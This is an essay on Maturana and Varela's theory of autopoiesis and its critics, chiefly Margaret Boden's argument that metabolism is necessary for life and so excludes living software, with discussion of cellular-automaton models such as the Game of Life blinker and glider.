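# Margaret Boden and Other Critics of Humberto Maturana's Theory of Autopoiesis

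## What Maturana and Varela claimed, 1970 to 1980

Autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making", is a theory of what makes a thing alive. Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed it in Santiago around 1970. They held that a living thing is a system that keeps producing its own components, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and that bacteria, oaks and people all count as alive for this one reason. They also equated life with cognition. Some critics call the definition vague or circular, some object that it excludes life made of software, and some reject the equation of life with cognition. The central critic is Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. She accepts much of the theory and argues that it makes metabolism essential to life and so excludes living software, but she denies that all living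 things have cognition.

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) brought together the theory's two founding essays, Maturana's *Biology of Cognition*, from 1970, and a joint essay first published in Spanish in 1972. In his introduction, Maturana traces the theory to the 1960s, when his medical students asked what living things had acquired when life began and had kept ever since. He could offer a list (reproduction, heredity, growth, irritability), but he could not tell when it was complete without already knowing what a living system was. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to the theory, Randall Beer observes that scientists usually answer the question "what is life?" by listing either material ingredients or typical characteristics. Maturana and Varela looked instead for an arrangement of processes that every living thing shares, whatever its materials.

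### A cell and a car factory

A cell's DNA helps to specify its proteins. Many of those proteins are enzymes, which help to make more proteins, more DNA, fats and sugars. Small molecules produced along the way set the speed of the reactions. Some of the products go into the membrane, which keeps everything else close enough together for the reactions to continue. Matter constantly flows in and out, but the cell persists because the reactions keep remaking the molecules that carry them out.

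Maturana and Varela generalize from this to define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components meeting two requirements. First, the components must continuously regenerate, through their interactions, the network that produced them. Second, they must make that network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by fixing where it lies and where it ends. Maturana and Varela number these requirements in their 1972 essay but don't name them. We can call the first the "closure condition" and the second the "boundary condition".

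Two non-living cases show why Maturana and Varela require both. In an autocatalytic reaction, chemicals speed up their own production, which looks like closure. They exclude it because a flask or other container sets the reaction's boundary, and the reaction did not make that container. A crystal has clear edges, but its organization consists of the positions of its parts, and it remains a crystal without any ongoing process.

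A car factory is a more instructive example of a system that is not autopoietic, because it constantly produces things. It turns steel into cars, but its presses do not make presses and its assembly line does not make the walls around it. Maturana and Varela call such a system allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. Their own example is the car, whose parts are made by processes independent of its running, so driving it does not replace the pistons. To resemble a cell, a factory would have to turn raw material into its own machines and walls, and keep doing so as they wore out, which is what Beer's title describes.

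They add that an autopoietic system, such as a cell, has no inputs or outputs. They mean that outside events disturb the cell, but its own make-up determines how it changes in response. The cell survives only those changes that leave the network running. A biologist may still describe sugar as an input and waste as an output. Maturana and Varela accept this description as legitimate, but say it treats the cell as if it were a factory.

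### Organization, structure and the physical space

A cell can replace nearly all its molecules and still be the same living cell. To explain this, Maturana and Varela distinguish organization from structure. Organization is the set of relations that makes a system the kind of thing it is. Structure is the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations between them. The cell's structure changes from minute to minute, while its organization, which is autopoiesis, has to stay constant. If it goes, the cell has died, whatever its molecules do next. (Maturana admitted in 1980 that the 1972 essay had not kept the two terms rigorously apart.)

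They also use the distinction to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings. A cell and its medium repeatedly disturb each other, and each disturbance triggers some change of structure. If the cell keeps its organization throughout, its structure ends up following the changes in the medium. Maturana calls this structural coupling. Any pliable system that keeps its organization through repeated encounters undergoes it, whether or not the system is alive. In living things, autopoiesis stays fixed while everything else changes.

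Maturana and Varela treat organization as a matter of relations only, so it does not depend on any particular material. They count living systems as machines, and they state explicitly that a machine's components can be anything that can stand in the required relations. Something could therefore be autopoietic without being made of matter, provided its components existed in some space where they could interact and form a boundary. For this reason, they define life more narrowly, making autopoiesis *in the physical space* the necessary and sufficient condition for a system to be living. The physical space is the one whose components have properties such as mass, force and distance.

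The qualifier "in the physical space" matters because the rest of the definition never mentions energy. Maturana and Varela grant that a real cell needs energy to drive its reactions, but they assign that need to the cell's structure and assume it is met wherever material components realize the organization. Only the qualifier ties life to matter, and Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, later read the concept as allowing artificial life made of chemicals but not life that exists only in a computer. The definition is otherwise broad enough to cover living things anywhere in the universe, with or without DNA and proteins. Maturana and Varela thought that, if they were right, people could build living systems at will.

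### The 1974 computer model

In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) presented the theory to English readers, along with a computer simulation of the simplest autopoietic system they could devise. The simulation runs on a square grid and is related to the cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change state in steps by fixed local rules). At the start, the grid contains one or more catalysts, and substrate, the raw material, fills the rest. A third kind of element, the link, appears only once the program is running.

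Three reactions can take place:

1. Production: where two neighbouring pieces of substrate lie next to a catalyst, they combine into one link. This leaves a hole, into which other substrate can drift. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
2. Bonding: a free link that meets another free link, or the loose end of a chain, can join it. Each link bonds to at most two others, so chains never branch, and a rule against sharp angles stops them from folding back on themselves.
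3. Decay: every link, free or bonded, has the same small chance at each step of falling apart into substrate.

The rules of movement matter just as much. Substrate drifts into empty squares and can slip through a chain one link thick. Free links and catalysts are heavier and push substrate out of their way, but a chain stops them. Links bonded into a chain do not move.

If a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst, the ring forms a membrane that lets substrate in but keeps the catalyst from getting out. The catalyst keeps making links from the incoming substrate, and these links are also trapped and drift around inside. Eventually a link in the membrane decays and leaves a gap. If a drifting link reaches the gap in time, it bonds into place and closes the ring again. The printouts in *Autopoiesis* show a ring forming around a catalyst and then repairing itself in this way.

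The repair is fragile because it depends on random movement at every stage. A ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space, and the larger it grows, the more often some part of it fails. Varela and colleagues found that a ring could last only if each link's chance of decaying stayed below about one in a hundred per step. McMullin and Varela (1997) later found that the published rules omit an interaction the model needs. In 1977 the systems theorist Milan Zeleny published his own version of the model, with the same basic ingredients.

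How does the ring measure up to the definition? The links that make up the membrane come from production inside it, and the membrane in turn confines the catalyst and the spare links, so that production can continue where repairs need it. If someone stopped the program, the pattern on the screen would look the same, but Varela and colleagues say that it would then be a crystal and no longer autopoietic. They close with a six-point test for deciding whether any given thing is autopoietic. It asks in turn:

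- whether the thing has boundaries that an observer can identify;
- whether it has components;
- whether the properties of those components account for how it works;
- whether the boundary holds together through the components' own interactions, as opposed to a line that the observer has drawn;
- whether the boundary's components come from processes within the system;
- whether the same is true of all its other components.

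The last question includes an exception for any component that the system does not produce, as long as it is permanent and needed to produce other components. The catalyst needs this exception because no reaction in the model produces one.

Varela and colleagues said that the ring satisfies the autopoietic organization within its own universe and is simpler than any known living system, but they did not call it alive. Their wording is looser in another passage of the 1974 paper, which equates autopoietic systems with living ones and leaves out the qualifier "in the physical space". A reader who had only that passage could fairly conclude that the ring is alive. The 1972 essay and the 1980 introduction both include the qualifier. In the 1974 paper, Varela and colleagues also proposed a material counterpart that nobody had yet tried to build. It was a liposome, a tiny bubble of fat molecules,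 whose membrane would consist of molecules made by reactions that can run only at the concentrations inside the bubble.

### What they drew from the definition

Maturana and Varela thought that several of the theory's most disputed claims followed from the definition. One is that autopoiesis does not come in degrees: "either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not." A network either forms a unit by producing itself or does not, so the first living thing cannot have come about through a series of half-living ones. We can imagine a chemical system that a small change would turn into a cell, but for Maturana and Varela it is an intermediate only in our description.

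Maturana and Varela left reproduction and evolution out of their definition of life. A cell has to exist before it can divide, and evolution requires reproduction with variation, so they considered both secondary to autopoiesis. By their definition, a cell that never divides is still fully alive. They suggested that reproduction may have begun as simple breakage. If the self-producing network is spread evenly through a system, a knock that splits the system can leave two working pieces. They also thought that biologists since Darwin had come to treat the individual as temporary and subordinate to the species, and they wanted to deny anyone a biological excuse for regarding individual people as dispensable.

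Maturana and Varela were equally critical of the language of information. They argued that DNA does not carry a message from parent to offspring, because a message passes between independent parties through something that plays no part in how either one works. DNA is a working component of the cell throughout, and a single process of self-production yields both the old cell and the new one. In their view, "coding" is therefore part of an observer's description of a cell, as are purpose, function, and the idea that an organism contains a representation of its environment. They allowed that representation may be useful as a metaphor, but thought it misleads anyone who wants to know how the organism works.

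If organisms do not represent the world, knowing must be explained in some other way. Maturana had been working towards such an explanation since his research on colour vision in the 1960s. He could not match the colours an observer sees to the light reaching the eye, but had more success relating retinal activity to the observer's experience of colour. He concluded that the nervous system determines its own activity and that the outside world only triggers it. He then asked how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately in its surroundings, rather than how it obtains information about them.

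In his 1970 essay, Maturana argues that living is itself "a process of cognition". He starts from the circle of reactions in the cell. Each state of the cell can lead to the next only if the surroundings supply certain conditions. A cell that runs on sugar, for example, is in effect relying on more sugar turning up. Maturana calls this a prediction, because the circular organization implies that an interaction that took place once will take place again. The prediction covers a class of events rather than a particular one, since any molecule of the sugar will do, and if it fails, the cell disintegrates. He therefore calls living systems inferential. He then defines cognition as acting, within the range of interactions that a system's organization allows, in ways that bear on the system's own maintenance. By this definition, every living thing has cognition, because it acts in this way for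 as long as it lives.

Maturana held that cognition does not require a brain. His examples include an organism that absorbs a molecule, setting off an enzyme reaction, and one that captures a photon and carries out a step of photosynthesis. In his view, a nervous system does not create cognition but expands it by widening the range of things to which an animal can respond. For example, a cat can react to a bird because its nervous system responds to relations among the active light receptors in its eye.

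## Charges of vagueness and circularity, and attempts at a precise definition, 1980s to 2026

By the 1980s sociologists and legal theorists had taken up autopoiesis alongside biologists, and they disagreed about what the word covered. In 1992 Gail Fleischaker edited an issue of the *International Journal of General Systems* on the dispute. Milan Zeleny, who had programmed his own version of the 1974 model, and Kevin Hufford argued there that a human family can be autopoietic. John Mingers, another systems theorist, disagreed. The six-point test from 1974 was meant for such questions but had not settled this one.

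The systems theorist Rod Swenson (1992) wrote one hostile paper in the issue. He rejected Maturana's theory of knowledge and complained that the theory of autopoiesis made too much of "closure" and neglected thermodynamics. He proposed instead "autocatakinetics", his word for systems, living or not, that hold together by using up differences in energy around them, as a tornado does. The complaint about closure is partly mistaken, because the word refers to a loop of processes, not a sealed container. The complaint about thermodynamics is stronger, because a definition that leaves out energy cannot explain why a starved cell falls apart.

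In 1990, the Italian political philosopher Danilo Zolo called the theory a "desolate theology". He objected that its language refers only to itself and cannot be checked against anything outside it. Pier Luigi Luisi, a sympathetic chemist who had known Varela for many years, conceded in his 2003 review *Autopoiesis* that it is difficult to get a complete and clear picture from the primary texts. He drew on his conversations with Varela to fill the gaps. Boden also complained about the prose.

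### Three meanings of "circular"

Readers who think autopoiesis sounds like a tautology are "on the right track", according to the journal *E:CO*'s introduction to a 2016 reprint of Swenson's paper. But people who call the theory circular may mean a loop of causes, a definition whose terms presuppose one another, or a claim that is true only by definition.

A causal loop, such as the one between a cell's enzymes and its membrane, is not a logical flaw. Kant described a similar loop in trees, whose roots and shoots depend on each other. The embryologist Paul Weiss compared an organism to a self-supporting arch, in which each stone stays up only because the others do. That is a factual claim about arches, and it would be false of a heap of stones. Since an arch cannot stand half finished, the comparison does raise the question of how such a loop could begin, but that is a problem for chemistry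 rather than logic.

Maturana and Varela's definition itself looks circular, but it can be used as a test. They identify the network by the components it produces, and the components as whatever the network produces, so a reader who has found neither seems to have nowhere to start. To apply the test, one picks out some processes and some things, then checks whether those processes make those things and those things keep the processes going. Mathematicians do the same when they say that the whole numbers are closed under addition, which is not considered circular.

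But the test works only if one already knows what counts as a process, a component or a boundary, and Maturana and Varela defined none of these precisely. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, points out that two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same system because they understand "process" differently. Gaul adds that the original wording allows trivial networks, in which no process depends on any other. This charge of circularity is therefore justified, but as a charge of vagueness.

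If "living" simply meant "autopoietic", the claim that all living things are autopoietic would be true by definition, and no discovery could count against it. Maturana and Varela mostly avoid this problem, because people could recognize bacteria and oaks as alive long before 1970. A bacterium that did not make its own membrane would therefore be serious evidence against their claim. The problem remains for cognition, because under Maturana's definition no experiment on a bacterium could show that it lacks cognition.

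### A missing rule and a disputed skin

The 1974 computer model was supposed to make the theory concrete. Barry McMullin set out to program it again in the 1990s. McMullin (1997) checked the published algorithm for clarity and consistency, then against the printed results, and reported significant discrepancies. McMullin and Varela found the most important omission only by reading unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

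The missing rule, which they call chain-based bond inhibition, stops a free link from bonding with another free link while it is next to a chain. Without it, the free links inside a ring soon bond to each other, so none are left to drift into a gap, and the ring does not survive its first serious break.

The definition did not cause this reporting error. Still, the published rules had a catalyst, a membrane and links that came from inside the membrane, which is everything the definition seems to require, so a reader could not have used the definition to tell that a rule was missing.

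A later dispute concerns where an organism ends. Some insects dive with a bubble of air trapped against their bodies. They need its oxygen to stay alive, and they must be alive to go up for another bubble. The bubble could be part of the insect under the closure condition, since trapping air belongs to the loop of processes that keeps the insect alive. But the boundary condition seems to exclude it, since the insect's body stops at its outer skin.

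In 2011 Nathaniel Virgo, Matthew Egbert and Tom Froese wrote about enactivism, the school that explains mind as the activity of a self-maintaining organism in its world. They argued that the boundary marks out a living thing as a unit in space but does not limit the autopoietic system to the processes inside it, and they found support for this in one of the founding texts.

Mario Villalobos and Pablo Razeto-Barry replied in *Are Living Beings Extended Autopoietic Systems?*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. In their view, Maturana and Varela wanted to identify living beings as separate bodies that exist in an environment but do not include it. They accept that a living body is normally part of a larger autopoietic system that includes the body's surroundings, but they deny that this larger system is the living being.

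Villalobos and Razeto-Barry are probably right about what Maturana and Varela intended, since the 1974 ring stops at its membrane. But they grant that the original definition gives some support to the wider reading, and they propose a more bodily definition to rule it out. The two halves of the original definition can apply to different things, and Maturana and Varela gave no rule for choosing between them.

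### Testing the definition on a blinker

In March 1993 McMullin asked readers of The Observer, a newsletter about autopoiesis, to identify the structure, organization and boundary of three simple patterns, and to say whether each was autopoietic. He also asked whether such questions have definite answers. One of the patterns was the block, a square of four cells that never changes. A reader, Conor Doherty, answered in The Observer that the block has a boundary and is organizationally closed. He thought it was more like a rock, though, and said it was "not really" autopoietic because it has no equivalent of metabolism.

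The patterns come from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell on a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. All the cells update at once.

Randall Beer began to work out the answers in *Autopoiesis and Cognition in the Game of Life* (2004), where he granted that the concept still needed much development. Gaul (2024), in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata*, complains that people have mostly developed the theory in words, and that some who did build models, such as Bourgine and Stewart, supplied the boundary themselves. Beer treats Conway's rules as a kind of chemistry. The ingredients of each reaction are a cell and its eight neighbours, and the product is that cell's next state. One reaction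 feeds another if its product is among the other's ingredients at the next step. Beer also counts the off cells immediately around a pattern as part of it, which gives the pattern a boundary.

The blinker is a row of three on cells. With the ring of twelve off cells around it, it has fifteen components. If the row is horizontal and the rest of the grid is empty, the rules give this:

| Cells | On neighbours | What happens |
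|---|---|---|
| The centre of the row | 2 | Stays on |
| The two ends of the row | 1 each | Go off |
| The cells directly above and below the centre | 3 each | Come on |
| The other ten cells of the ring | 1 or 2 each | Stay off |

The row is now vertical. At the next step, the top and bottom cells turn off and the cells to the left and right of the centre turn on, which makes the row horizontal again.

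The pattern meets the closure condition because each step's reactions supply the on cells that the next step's reactions need, and the loop closes after two steps. At the first step, the three cells in the horizontal row turn on the cells above and below the centre, which stays on. The cell to the left of the centre then has three on neighbours, so it comes on at the second step. The ends of the row must also go off, because otherwise the centre would have four on neighbours and go off at the next step.

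The boundary condition requires that the ring help to keep the reactions going and that the reactions produce the ring. The blinker meets the first requirement. All eight neighbours of any on cell lie in the row or the ring, so nothing further out can affect the row without first changing the ring. The centre cell also survives partly because the ring cells next to it are off.

When the blinker's row turns upright, it needs a new ring of twelve off cells. Reactions inside the old pattern produce six of them. The other six, three beyond each tip, lay outside the old pattern and are off only because the surroundings were empty. Gaul accepts this and describes blinkers as constantly shedding components and taking in others that their surroundings have made. A real cell also takes in molecules, but it builds its membrane itself, and the 1974 test requires the boundary's components to come from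 processes within the system. Read strictly, the blinker meets that requirement for only six of the twelve cells.

Beer's verdict is more generous. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (Turney, 2021) reports Beer's 2015 conclusion that the block, the blinker and the glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) all meet both conditions. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer wrote more carefully that the glider's network satisfies "an interpretation of" them.

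Whether the block is autopoietic depends on what counts as a reaction. Each of its on cells has three on neighbours and stays on, and no cell in the surrounding ring has more than two, so the ring stays off and the pattern never changes. But the rules determine every cell afresh at each step, and Beer counts keeping a cell on as a reaction. Anyone who does not will side with Doherty and call the block a rock, and Maturana and Varela had themselves excluded crystals. Turney goes further than Beer and assumes, without a formal proof, that every stable, repeating or travelling pattern the game leaves behind is autopoietic. Searches have found 159,347 kinds of these patterns. If Turney is right, "autopoietic" in the Game of Life means little more than "persistent".

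The glider is a better example of what the method can do. It consists of five on cells and seventeen off cells, and it can take sixteen forms at any one place. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) sets out the glider's whole organization as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes feed nothing further in the network and correspond to waste that the glider sheds.

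From this network they calculated which arrangements of nearby grid cells a glider can survive, and found that only about one in 800 leaves it intact. These limits follow from the glider's organization, whereas modellers usually set the limits of survival by hand, for instance by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical runs low. No one could have calculated the glider's limits from the 1972 definition.

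### Rosen's loop and other restatements

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, had been working on the same circle since the late 1950s. In his (M,R) systems, the letters stand for metabolism and repair. Rosen leaves out the chemistry and treats each activity of a cell as a function, which turns one thing into another. Metabolism, *f*, turns food *a* into products *b*. The machinery that carries out *f* wears out, so a repair function, Φ, uses the products to make *f* again. But then something has to replace Φ, and a third machine would need a fourth. Rosen closed the loop without adding any more machines:

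*f*(*a*) = *b*, Φ(*b*) = *f*, β(*f*) = Φ

The last function, β, restores the repair function, Φ. Rosen showed that the products *b* can serve as β if only one Φ could turn this *b* into this *f*, because *b* and *f* then determine Φ.

In *Autopoietic and (M,R) Systems* (2003), Juan Carlos Letelier, Gonzalo Marín and Jorge Mpodozis argued that all autopoietic systems are (M,R) systems. The reverse does not hold, because Rosen's equations state the closure condition exactly but omit the boundary condition, with nothing like a membrane. His equations help answer the charge of circularity by showing that a system can make all its own machinery without contradiction.

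Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis also combined their result with Rosen's theorems to outline a proof that no computer can simulate an autopoietic system. If the proof holds, Varela was wrong about the ring of 1974. There is good reason to doubt the proof, however, because in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a standard notation for computable functions.

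In *Autopoiesis 40 Years Later* (2012), Razeto-Barry blamed ambiguities in the original definitions for contradictory readings of autopoiesis and for biologists' failure to adopt the concept. He denied that it was empty or trivial, and proposed a shorter and more exact definition. He thought "molecular autopoiesis" correctly separates the living from the non-living. "Molecular" serves the same purpose as the 1972 phrase "in the physical space", but is plainer. Seven years later, he and Villalobos revised the definition again to exclude anything outside an organism's body.

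Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, replaces the definition with a ratio, the complexity of a system divided by the complexity of its environment. This ratio is above one for a set of self-organizing traffic lights at almost every traffic density. The measure is precise, but traffic lights do not produce themselves, and self-production was the point of the original idea.

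### Matter, energy and a glider that needs a coarse grid

The reactions of a blinker in the Game of Life need no fuel, and its components have no mass. Tom Froese and John Stewart thought this problem went back to the theory's origins. In *Life After Ashby* (2010), they connected autopoiesis with the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built a machine called the homeostat. When a disturbance pushed the homeostat's variables out of bounds, it changed its own internal connections until they settled again. Maturana and Varela's living machine likewise keeps its own organization constant. Froese and Stewart objected that such an abstract theory leaves out the matter and energy that real organisms depend on.

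Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, reply that Ashby is the wrong predecessor for autopoiesis, because his framework and Maturana and Varela's rest on different and often incompatible assumptions. They consider Rosen, Weiss and the psychologist Jean Piaget better guides. On their reading, autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and built-in instability. A cell's parts break down and the cell has to keep remaking them, whereas the parts of Ashby's homeostat would still be there if someone switched it off.

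This is a fair account of the cell, and of the 1974 ring with its decaying links. It fits the 1972 essay less well, because Maturana and Varela left open what a machine is made of. Maturana later took a stricter view. According to Gaul, he made it clear in 2002 that he thought autopoiesis could exist only among molecules. That answers Froese and Stewart, but it also means that no pattern in the Game of Life is autopoietic and that Beer's results are about an analogy.

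Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, raises a related difficulty about what should count as self-maintenance. Lenia is a family of cellular automata in which cells take any value from 0 to 1 and equations govern how the values change. A computer has to run it in small steps of time and space, and finer steps should give more accurate results, but Davis describes a glider that disappears when the steps are too fine. With a time step of 0.2, it lasted for 100 updates. It disappeared sooner with a coarser step of 0.26, with a finer step of 0.17, and when the grid was too fine. Earlier researchers had suspected that such failures came from the way standard Lenia cuts off values below 0 or above 1, but Davis's glider failed in a variant that does not need the cut-off.

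Davis counted the glider as stable while the sum of its cell values stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times the starting total, limits based on observations of how much a stable glider normally varies. This is a reasonable way to tell whether a pattern persists, but it tests neither of Maturana and Varela's conditions, and a puddle that rain refilled as fast as it drained would pass. Beer and colleagues derived their glider's limits from its own network of processes, but nobody has yet done this for Davis's glider. Any such network would also have to account for the computer's step size, which the glider depends on but does not produce.

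## Boden's argument that software cannot be alive, 1998 onwards

Researchers can use gliders and blinkers to test the definition of autopoiesis whether or not such patterns are alive. Some people in artificial life, or A-Life, aimed to create living things in software. Christopher Langton, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1986 that its ultimate goal was to build computer models so lifelike that they would stop being models of life and become examples of it. Boden uses the term strong A-Life for the thesis that creatures existing only in a computer's virtual world can be literally alive. She opposed it in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, a 1998 report that became a journal article in 1999, and again in *Autopoiesis and Life* (2000). She did not object to weak A-Life, which uses computer models to study life without claiming that the models are alive.

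Tom Ray, a tropical botanist, thought he had already created living software. His program Tierra is an artificial universe in which machine instructions stand for matter, processor time for energy and computer memory for space, as Rennard (2004) explains in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*. Its creatures are strings of code that copy themselves, and occasional errors in running the code produce variation. Shorter creatures do well because more of them fit into the memory. Some lose their copying instructions and become parasites that use a neighbour's to reproduce. Ray later released his creatures onto a network of computers that made spare memory available, and described this as an experiment in creating new forms of life.

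Boden starts from nine properties that people normally associate with life: self-organization, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. Defenders of strong A-Life can describe eight of these without mentioning matter or energy. They can describe reproduction as self-copying, for instance. Metabolism is the obvious exception, so the dispute depends on what "metabolism" means.

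### Three senses of metabolism

In its weakest sense, metabolism means only dependence on energy. Langton and Ray pointed out that virtual creatures meet this definition, because they cease to exist if the computer loses power. But an active volcano also depends on energy, and Boden notes that, unlike living things, a volcano does not collect, store or budget it.

A stronger sense requires each individual to have its own packet of energy, which it uses for its behaviour and has to renew. Elmer and Elsie, the small robot tortoises that Grey Walter built around 1950, meet this requirement because they drove around the floor on batteries that they recharged from time to time. An ordinary virtual animal does not, because its "energy level" is a number that may fall when it fights and rise when it eats, while the computer running it draws electricity from the same plug throughout.

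In *Autopoiesis and Life*, Boden imagines a computer with a separate power source for each virtual creature in it. Such creatures would have metabolism in this stronger sense, much as the tortoises do. Rewiring the machine would therefore remove the objection that virtual creatures lack this kind of metabolism, so it is not an objection to strong A-Life in principle. The abstract of Boden's 1999 article is too sweeping when it says that this sense excludes strong A-Life. So is the abstract of Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, which adapts the article to the problem of recognizing life from elsewhere.

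Boden's objection in principle rests on the third and strongest sense of metabolism, in which an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to behave. Biologists normally mean this sense, because they cannot take an organism's body for granted. Boden argues that this kind of metabolism has to be complicated. An organism cannot create matter from nothing, so it must synthesize the molecules it consists of. These molecules tend towards disorder, so it needs a constant exchange of energy with its surroundings. If it stored no energy, the first shortage would kill it. It therefore converts energy into substances it can store and others it can use, such as ATP, and has to get rid of the waste.

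Ray's programs do none of this, and neither do the tortoises. A tortoise recharges its battery, but it cannot grow a new wheel.

### The norns and their 255 chemicals

Boden tests her view on *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game that models metabolism as well as behaviour. The player hatches and raises small furry animals called norns, teaches them simple words, and protects them from predators called grendels. Each norn starts with a network of 1,000 simulated neurons and 5,000 connections, whose strengths change with experience. It also has a simulated body chemistry of 255 substances that combine, decay and speed up one another's reactions. The game uses these to model how norns use glucose, react to poisons and produce antibodies. Steve Grand, its main designer, considered norns a primitive form of life, and some players mourned when one died.

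Boden replies that a norn contains no real glucose and so has no real metabolism. She adds that the simulated chemistry is implausible, since the designers assigned functions to the 255 substances at random. This second objection matters less, because even a perfect simulation would contain no real glucose.

Boden does, however, accept that some of what happens in the game is real. Strictly, she says, words such as "eat", "food" and "poison" belong in inverted commas when we talk about norns, but "learn" does not, because a norn's behaviour really changes as a result of its history. This makes her position more careful than the slogan that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Software can learn because learning is a change in behaviour, but a norn cannot metabolise, because metabolism makes a body out of matter and a norn has no such body. Whether software can be alive therefore depends on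 whether life is more like learning or more like metabolism.

### From autopoiesis to metabolism

Maturana and Varela had answered that question by requiring autopoiesis in the physical space, and in *Autopoiesis and Life* Boden takes their condition as her starting point. We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A thing is alive only if it is autopoietic in the physical space.
2. A thing that is autopoietic in the physical space makes and maintains its own material body, including its boundary.
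3. Making and maintaining a material body requires third-sense metabolism.
4. A virtual creature does not make or maintain a material body. Other people make the machine it runs on, and an engineer, not the creature, maintains any boundary it has.
5. So no virtual creature is alive.

The point about the engineer also deals with the computer with many power sources. Someone could give each virtual animal its own chip, battery and casing, and the casing would separate it physically from everything else. But the animal would not have made the casing and could not mend it.

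Maturana, Varela and Zeleny, like Boden, did not consider a computer model of autopoiesis to be alive. Boden describes Zeleny's model at length and accepts it as autopoietic, though not in the physical space. Her opponents on whether software can be alive are Langton and Ray.

Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, had already argued from the same definition that programs cannot be alive. He imagined a Game of Life built from real switches, one for each cell. The blinker would still not be autopoietic in physical space, because the manufacturer would have fixed the layout of the switches and wires. He did count the blinker as autopoietic within the game, eight years before *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* examined the glider.

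Dorin judged Tierra more harshly. A Tierra program's code does not change after its parent writes it, and copying that code produces another program without maintaining the first. He concluded that Ray's creatures are not autopoietic even in their own virtual space. This objection is harder for Ray to answer than Boden's, because dropping the word "physical" would not meet it. But Dorin went too far in claiming that the parts of a program do not affect one another causally. A cell in the Game of Life comes on because of the voltages that represent its neighbours.

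It is also unclear which thing is supposed to be alive. Boden says that virtual creatures exist physically in a computer's electronics but do not have bodies. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, considers what else they might be. He argues that an abstract pattern of information cannot be an organism, because organisms grow and die and a pattern never changes. Corrupting one copy of a program, for example, does not change the program itself. He also doubts that an electronic process could be an organism. An elephant's metabolism is a process too, so if processes could be organisms, there would be two elephants wherever we see one, the five-ton animal and its metabolism.

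Olson concludes that the most defensible candidate for a virtual creature is a piece of hardware, a spidery object of metal and silicon unified by electronic activity as a bacterium is unified by chemistry. If he is right, virtual creatures have bodies, and Boden's description of them is wrong. Her argument still holds, because a running program does not make the silicon or replace it when it fails. But defenders of strong A-Life now have a clearer reply, that a living thing need not build its own body.

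### Where metabolism and autopoiesis differ

Boden's third-sense metabolism and autopoiesis in the physical space are similar enough that both exclude software. They would differ over a frozen spore if biochemists found that all activity in it had stopped. Boden would call the spore dormant, provided it could start again, but Maturana and Varela say that a living system that loses its autopoiesis has died. Her view fits ordinary speech better, and it means that she cannot exclude software merely because someone can pause it.

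Unlike Maturana and Varela, Boden keeps reproduction on her list of the features of life, and she provisionally adds evolution because it explains so much in biology. She recognizes that a mule is alive but cannot reproduce, and that a population that stopped evolving would no longer count as alive. Treating evolution as essential also makes the population the basic living thing, whereas metabolism belongs to individuals.

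Maturana and Varela differ from Boden most in the importance they give to the boundary. Many researchers think that life may have started with networks of chemicals that promoted one another's production, and they study these networks as early metabolism. Maturana and Varela do not count such networks as living until they make their own membrane. Boden grants that few people would call a metabolic network in a test tube alive, but her framing leaves more room to ask how metabolism developed before cells existed.

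Boden prefers the term "metabolism", partly because she rejects the claim that all living things have cognition and partly because of Maturana and Varela's "often tortuous prose". Metabolism is a familiar idea, but "autopoiesis" expresses more directly that the norns and the tortoises do not make their own bodies.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Functionalists hold that something is a mind or a living thing because of how its parts and processes relate to one another, whatever they consist of. Rennard compares this with transport, which cars, planes and roller skates all provide. He also reports the A-Life researcher S. Rasmussen's argument that life in a computer is possible because a computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and we have criteria for telling living things from others. This argument does not show that a simulation of life is itself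 alive. Functionalists supply the missing step by saying that life consists in the pattern of relations, which the simulation shares.

Boden considers the functionalist proposal to delete metabolism from the list of vital properties. Such lists do change. She was willing to add evolution, and Langton hoped to add a numerical measure of order and novelty. But she argues that there are strong scientific reasons to consider evolution essential, and that advances in biochemistry have only reinforced the everyday assumption that metabolism is crucial. She says the only reason to delete metabolism is a functionalist view of life in general, which begs the question.

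A functionalist can in turn accuse Boden of begging the question, since requiring life to be autopoietic *in the physical space* excludes software by definition. Boden does offer independent support for the requirement, but it does not show that all life must meet it. Every organism we know of metabolizes, but they also share a genetic code, which neither she nor Maturana and Varela consider essential to life. Rennard calls this the small sample problem, because with only one example of life, we cannot tell which of its features are essential. Boden also argues that any creature with a self-maintaining body must metabolize, because bodies decay. That is convincing for creatures with bodies, but a functionalist doubts that living things need bodies.

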